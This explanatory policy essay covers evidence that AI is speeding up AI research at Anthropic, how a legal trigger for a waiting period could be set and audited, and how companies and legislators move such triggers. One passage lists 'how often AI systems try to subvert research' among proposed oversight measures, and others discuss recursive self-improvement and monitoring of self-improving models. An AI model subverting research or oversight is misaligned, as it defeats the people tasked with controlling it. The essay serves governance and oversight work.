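Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was making them 19% slower. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR could not complete a follow-up because developers were unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions.

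Even an accurate estimate of personal productivity would not show how fast a company is progressing. If AI does half of a project 12 times as fast but the other half takes as long as before, the whole project gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's November study of Anthropic looked at results instead, and found that progress on the company's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The study also counted unreleased models, and an earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7.

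AI agents working alone have done much worse. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment that gave agents six days to investigate questions from two unpublished research papers. The papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they were poor at choosing what to pursue and when to give up. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the result is compatible with METR's finding because AI can speed up a team of researchers without being able to replace them.

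### Would the trigger work?

Suppose a law imposed a waiting period on the use of new models in AI research once AI had doubled a company's rate of progress. METR's interval for Anthropic's total acceleration includes values below and above 2, so even if AI had caused all of the acceleration, the evidence would not show whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. Legislators would need to decide in advance whether the waiting period starts when the middle estimate reaches 2 or when the top of the interval does. Using the top would be more cautious but would cause more false alarms.

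It is also unclear whether doubling is the right threshold. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated in September that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. After METR's study, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggested that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by Bodkin and colleagues, one researcher objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger.

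Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures, since each has different weaknesses. They propose 14, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing power, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. For example, it would be concerning if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while defects in its AI-written work increased, even if its rate of progress hadn't changed. Several measures are also harder for a company to manipulate than one.

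METR is only partly independent of the companies whose models it evaluates. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator with a legal duty to keep them confidential.

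The companies' current responses are weaker than the one in this example. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said what level of its published automation measures would lead to limits. OpenAI has a separate threshold for self-improvement capability. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released after rating it "High" for this capability, and the company responded with stronger safeguards and monitoring.

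Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that could help decide when to lift the restriction. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they failed, the company would have to hold back every system that depended on that work until they could show they understood it. They could appeal to a review board.

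If staff don't understand a quarter of the company's research, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. A company could pass every audit and still be moving dangerously fast, so audits can't replace a measure of speed. But a regulator could impose the waiting period when research accelerates and shorten it only for companies whose staff still understand what AI is producing.

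### Can anyone move the trigger?

Critics object that companies change triggers that become inconvenient. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop is the clearest example. Holden Karnofsky, who defended rough if-then commitments in 2024, supported that change and now prefers aspirational goals to specific commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that the new policy relies mainly on trust, because the company can rewrite it at any time. After METR's November study, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

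Supporters of triggers reply that legislators can write them into law, which a company can't amend by itself. A court can also enforce the law, as Germany's Constitutional Court did when it ordered changes to the country's climate law. But legislators can move triggers, as the European Union did when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI. They can also set triggers too high in the first place. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made it extremely hard for the US government to block a model.

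Changing a trigger is sometimes justified, because legislators who set one early may choose the wrong number. To stop an agency from raising the threshold just as a company is about to cross it, a law could require the agency to publish its reasons and wait a year before any relaxation takes effect, while allowing it to tighten the trigger immediately. A legislature could still repeal the whole law, but only by a public vote.
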